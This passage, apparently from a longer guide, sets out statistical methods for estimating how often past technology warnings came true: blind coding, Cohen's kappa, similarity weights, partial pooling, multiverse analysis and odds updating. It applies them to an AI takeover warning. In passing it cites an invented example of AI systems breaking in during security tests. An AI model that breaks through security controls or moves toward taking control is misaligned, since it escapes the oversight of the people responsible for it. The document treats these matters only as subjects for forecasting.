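A feature belongs on the list if there is a reason to expect it to affect how often warnings come true. Resemblance alone isn't enough. AI runs on computers, as did the programs with the year 2000 bug, but that doesn't make warnings about the two equally reliable. Whether a warning depends on a new mechanism belongs on the list, because a new mechanism adds steps at which the warning can fail. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide to checking how results depend on choices such as which features to use, write that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely rest on strong theory.

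Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, set three conditions for a reasonable analysis: it should fit the theory, be statistically valid and not duplicate another analysis. They had regressions in mind, but the conditions also suit filters for selecting past warnings. A filter that keeps only warnings of human extinction fails the second condition, since nobody could ever record one that came true. Filters for "end of civilisation" and "end of human control" may fail the third, because they could easily select the same warnings.

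Fixing the filters in advance stops people from adjusting them until the rate looks right. It works less well for famous warnings, because anyone who writes a filter already knows how leaded petrol and the year 2000 bug turned out. In *Improving Transparency*, the psychologist Amy Orben describes the same difficulty with large public surveys, whose data are free online, so researchers can't convincingly show they hadn't already looked. Collecting the cases after fixing the filters helps, especially if somebody else collects them and includes obscure warnings from old newspapers and hearings.

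A filter chosen without knowing the outcomes is still only one of several reasonable filters. Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency*, make this point about registering a study in advance, which doesn't show how the result would have changed under the other choices.

### Coding without knowing the verdicts

In an early experiment, experimenters gave students ordinary rats at random. Students who believed their rats were bred to solve mazes recorded better performances than students who believed the opposite. Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, looked for the same effect in published research. They compared 83 pairs of similar experiments in evolutionary biology, one blind and one not. The non-blind experiment reported the larger effect in 63% of pairs, and effects were on average about 27% larger without blinding. The paired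 experiments could have differed in other ways, so clinical trials in which blind and non-blind assessors judged the same patients provide better evidence. In those trials, the non-blind assessors saw substantially more benefit from the treatment.

Expectations can influence how someone codes an old warning at least as much as how someone times a rat. The reader of Gelman's post who scored the radon warning as accurate also changed Green and Armstrong's code for the effect of government policy from "harmful" to "uncertain". Neither that reader nor Green and Armstrong coded the case blind. The codes for accuracy and policy effect largely determine what people are likely to conclude from the case.

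Blinding is harder with warnings than with rats, because coders may recognise the case. One person can remove names, dates and products from each warning before the coders see it, but many people would still recognise CFCs and the ozone layer from a description of a chemical that thins a layer of the upper atmosphere. Using a language model as the coder doesn't help, because its training text includes the outcomes. Researchers can at best ask the coders afterwards which cases they recognised and check whether they coded those differently.

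Two coders should work separately, so that others can see how far the codes depend on the person. The usual measure is *Cohen's kappa*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen. If Po is the share of cases on which the coders agree and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe)

Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes it as the agreement that remains after removing what chance would produce.

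Suppose two people code 50 warnings for agency. Both say yes to 10 and no to 30, and they disagree on the other 10, with each saying yes to five. They agree on 80% of cases. But each says yes 30% of the time, so two people guessing at that rate would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 58%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.52.

Whether 0.52 is good enough is a matter of judgment. On a common scale by Landis and Koch, it is "moderate". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study that used this scale to compare doctors' readings of broken shoulders, acknowledges that the scale's cut-offs are arbitrary. On McHugh's stricter scale, described in *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, 0.52 is "weak" and only values of 0.80 and above are "strong".

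Kappa is lower when a feature is rare, even if the coders agree just as often. If both coders had said yes to only 2 warnings and no to 38, and again disagreed on 10, they would still agree on 80% of cases, but kappa would fall to 0.17. So the report should also give the raw counts. When kappa is low, the coders should rewrite the definition and try it on fresh cases. If they still disagree, they should compute the base rate separately from each coder's answers.

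### Weights instead of filters

A filter excludes any warning that misses one criterion. Each past case can instead be given a weight between 0 and 1 according to its similarity. *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (Billot, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) justifies this approach by showing, roughly, that if someone's belief based on two merged sets of cases always lies between their beliefs based on each set alone, they must be taking a similarity-weighted average of past cases.

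There is also some evidence that it works. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) found in *Robust analogizing and the outside view* that similarity-based forecasts of film revenue beat regression models. In a second test, on private-equity investments, using a whole reference class worked better than using a few analogies the decision maker already knew. Films are an easy case, though, because there are many of them and their earnings are undisputed.

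If w is a case's weight and y is 1 if the warning came true and 0 if it didn't, the estimate is

(0.5 + sum of w·y)/(1 + sum of w)

This is the Jeffreys estimate used so far when every weight is 1, and an ordinary filter when each weight is either 0 or 1.

The example below compares five old warnings with Christiano's takeover warning. Each old warning's weight starts at 1 and halves for each of the five features on which that warning differs from Christiano's. The halving rule is invented, but anyone can apply it and get the same weights.

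| Warning | Features that differ | Weight w | y | w·y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition, 1942 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Computer viruses, 1984 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Antibiotic resistance, 1945 | 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Leaded petrol, 1925 | 4 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Sum | | 1.1875 | | 0.4375 |

The estimate is 43% (0.9375/2.1875), compared with 58% if all five cases count equally. Applying the same rule to all ten resolved warnings in the earlier twelve-case table gives 41%, so the choice of these five made little difference to the estimate.

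The *effective sample size* shows whether a few cases dominate:

(sum of w)²/(sum of w²)

The effective sample size here is 1.41/0.39, or about 3.6 of a possible 5. It doesn't show how relevant the cases are. If all five had a weight of 0.1, the effective sample size would still be 5, although together they would count as half a case. The sum of the weights is a better guide to relevance. In this example it is about 1.2, so the five famous warnings together count as barely more evidence than one perfect match.

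A forecaster who sets weights case by case can steer the result as easily as with filters. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, propose estimating the similarity function from the data, so that the forecaster doesn't choose it. Ten resolved warnings are far too few for that. Until someone builds a much longer list, the best available option is to set weights by a simple public rule, such as halving, and repeat the calculation under a different rule.

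### Borrowing from the whole list

*Partial pooling* pulls the rate of a small subset towards the rate of the whole list, and pulls harder the smaller the subset is. A simple version is

(k + m·p)/(n + m)

where k of the n warnings in the subset came true, p is the rate for the whole list, and m sets the strength of the pull. The Jeffreys estimate is the special case in which p is 50% and m is 1.

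Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 of 4 warnings in a subset came true, and that the full list has Mazur's overall rate of 58%. With m set to 4, the pooled estimate is (1 + 4 × 0.58)/(4 + 4), or about 42%, halfway between the subset's rate and the overall rate. A subset with 10 true warnings out of 40 has the same raw rate of 25%, but its pooled estimate is 28%, because the overall rate is still weighted as only 4 cases, compared with 40 in the subset.

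The value of m should depend on how much the subsets' underlying rates differ. If the observed rates vary no more than chance would explain, m should be large. Statisticians estimate the underlying variation with a *hierarchical model*, which fits all the groups at once, and Steegen et al. recommend such models when an analysis involves many comparisons. A short list of warnings has too little data to estimate m precisely, and the choice affects the result. In the example, m = 1 gives 32% and m = 12 gives 50%, so the report should show results for more than one value.

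Pooling also assumes that the subset is typical of the list, which is hard to believe for extinction warnings. Pooling two false extinction warnings with Mazur's health scares at m = 4 would give an estimate of 39%, but that number comes almost entirely from warnings about things like mercury in fish. A subset of severe warnings should therefore be pooled only with other severe warnings, or not at all.

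### Running every defensible filter

Steegen et al. call the set of results from all reasonable choices a *multiverse*. Their example was a pair of studies reporting that fertility affects women's religiosity differently depending on whether they are single. The original researchers had to make five choices when preparing the data, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile and whether a woman "dating or involved with only one partner" counts as single. Steegen et al. took many of the alternatives from other work the same researchers had published.

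Of the 120 consistent combinations of choices in the first study, only 7 gave a statistically significant result, including the published one. In the second study, 88 of 210 combinations gave a significant result. Much of the variation came from how the researchers classified relationships, so a clearer question would have resolved more of the uncertainty than a larger sample.

*Specification-curve analysis*, a closely related method, ranks all the results on one graph and tests them together. Simonsohn and colleagues applied it to the claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They found 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the data, with estimates ranging from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Only 37 of these analyses supported the claim with statistical significance. They then shuffled the names among the hurricanes many times to see what chance alone would produce, and the real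 results did not stand out from the shuffled ones. The same test would work on warnings. Shuffling the verdicts among them at random would show how much the filters' rates differ by chance.

Orben used the method on a current warning about technology, that screens harm teenagers' well-being. The data came from three surveys covering 355,358 adolescents, and could be analysed in 372, 40,966 and about 604 million ways, respectively. Orben ran all of the analyses for the first two surveys and 20,004 for the third. The median associations were −0.035, −0.005 and −0.032. An association of −0.035 means that a teenager one standard deviation above average in technology use scores 0.035 standard deviations lower on well-being. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being.

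The argument continued after six hundred million analyses. Other researchers reanalysed the same surveys and reproduced the results, then changed which analyses counted as reasonable. They separated social media from television and girls from boys, and dropped control variables that might be part of how the harm happens. For girls' social media use, the median associations were between −0.11 and −0.24. *Social media and youth mental health* (2024) takes the opposing side, arguing that models that ignore other influences on mental health lead to biased conclusions.

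An optimist and a pessimist should each propose filters, because one team can leave out choices it dislikes even if it publishes every analysis it runs. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) goes further and has many researchers propose the choices. Simonsohn and colleagues distinguish between people who agree on which analyses are valid but report different ones, and people who disagree on which are valid. Publishing every analysis resolves the first kind of dispute but only clarifies the second. None of this fixes a list that is missing forgotten false alarms, and every filter applied to such a list will overstate how often warnings came true.

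A small multiverse analysis is easy to run for the takeover warning, using the ten resolved warnings as cases. Each of the five filters can be on or off, which makes 32 combinations. Twelve leave no cases, and the other 20 give Jeffreys estimates from 10% to 70%, with a median of 25%.

That median is misleading because many of the 20 combinations contain the same cases. Six contain only atmospheric ignition, and several others duplicate each other, so there are only ten different sets. Counting each set once raises the median to 46%. Someone who wanted a lower figure could add more filters that isolate the ignition case while appearing more thorough.

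Freitas-Groff gives reference classes less weight when they largely repeat each other, and publishes the spreadsheet so that others can change the weights. The result still depends heavily on how the classes are averaged. For extinction within fifty years, the arithmetic mean across the classes is about 3.8% and the geometric mean is about 0.03%. Any report should therefore give the range first, with an average only as an extra.

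### Adding evidence about AI

A base rate from past warnings is a starting point, and evidence about AI itself should then move it. Freitas-Groff suggests doing this with odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the warning were true than if it were false. Then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In the earlier invented example, AI break-ins during security tests were 1.5 times as likely if a takeover was coming as if it wasn't. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises them from 0.25 to 0.375, a probability of 27%.

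The calculation should be run from both ends of the range. Starting from 10% gives the 14% found earlier, and starting from 70% gives 78%. The calculation also shows how strong the evidence for a position must be, so readers can ask anyone who holds that position to produce it. Someone who accepts a 10% base rate but believes the risk is 50% needs evidence that is nine times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false. Someone who accepts 70% but believes the risk is 10% needs evidence that is 21 times as likely if the warning is false as if it is true.

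We can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we assume the warning is true or false. Similar break-ins at three companies, all during security tests, don't meet this condition, so we can't count them as three factors of 1.5.

Counting a feature twice is a more tempting mistake. In the twelve-case example, keeping only warnings from people in the field raised the estimate from 50% to 69%, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. If someone then cites AI researchers' worry as new evidence and multiplies by 2.2 again, the estimate rises to 83%. This counts the researchers' expertise twice, because it was already used to choose the cases. An experiment they ran last month can still count, since it played no part in that choice. Likewise, someone who filters for agency can't then cite the fact that AI acts by itself as a further reason for alarm. Evidence that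 AI can make long plans would still be new, since none of the old technologies could do so.

### Signs of a steered subset

Readers often see only the finished number and a sentence about how someone got it. Several things should make them suspicious:

- **A criterion that fits one case.** "Warnings about self-copying things, except bacteria" removes antibiotic resistance and recombinant DNA, and it is hard to think of a reason for it that doesn't mention them.
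- **A rate that collapses when one case goes.** If one of two warnings came true, the Jeffreys estimate is 50%. Without the true one it is 25%, and without the false one 75%.
- **A criterion that depends on the verdict.** Collections of "scares" or "ignored warnings" have their answer built in.
- **An odd cut-off.** A limit of twelve years invites the question of what happened in year thirteen.
- **A lopsided scale.** A commenter on Gelman's post noticed that Green and Armstrong could code government policy as harmful, ineffective, uncertain or effective, so only one option in four was favourable.
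- **No list of exclusions.** Without one, nobody can try putting a case back.

These are reasons to ask for the data, but they don't prove bad faith. An honest researcher with two or three cases will almost always fail the second test.
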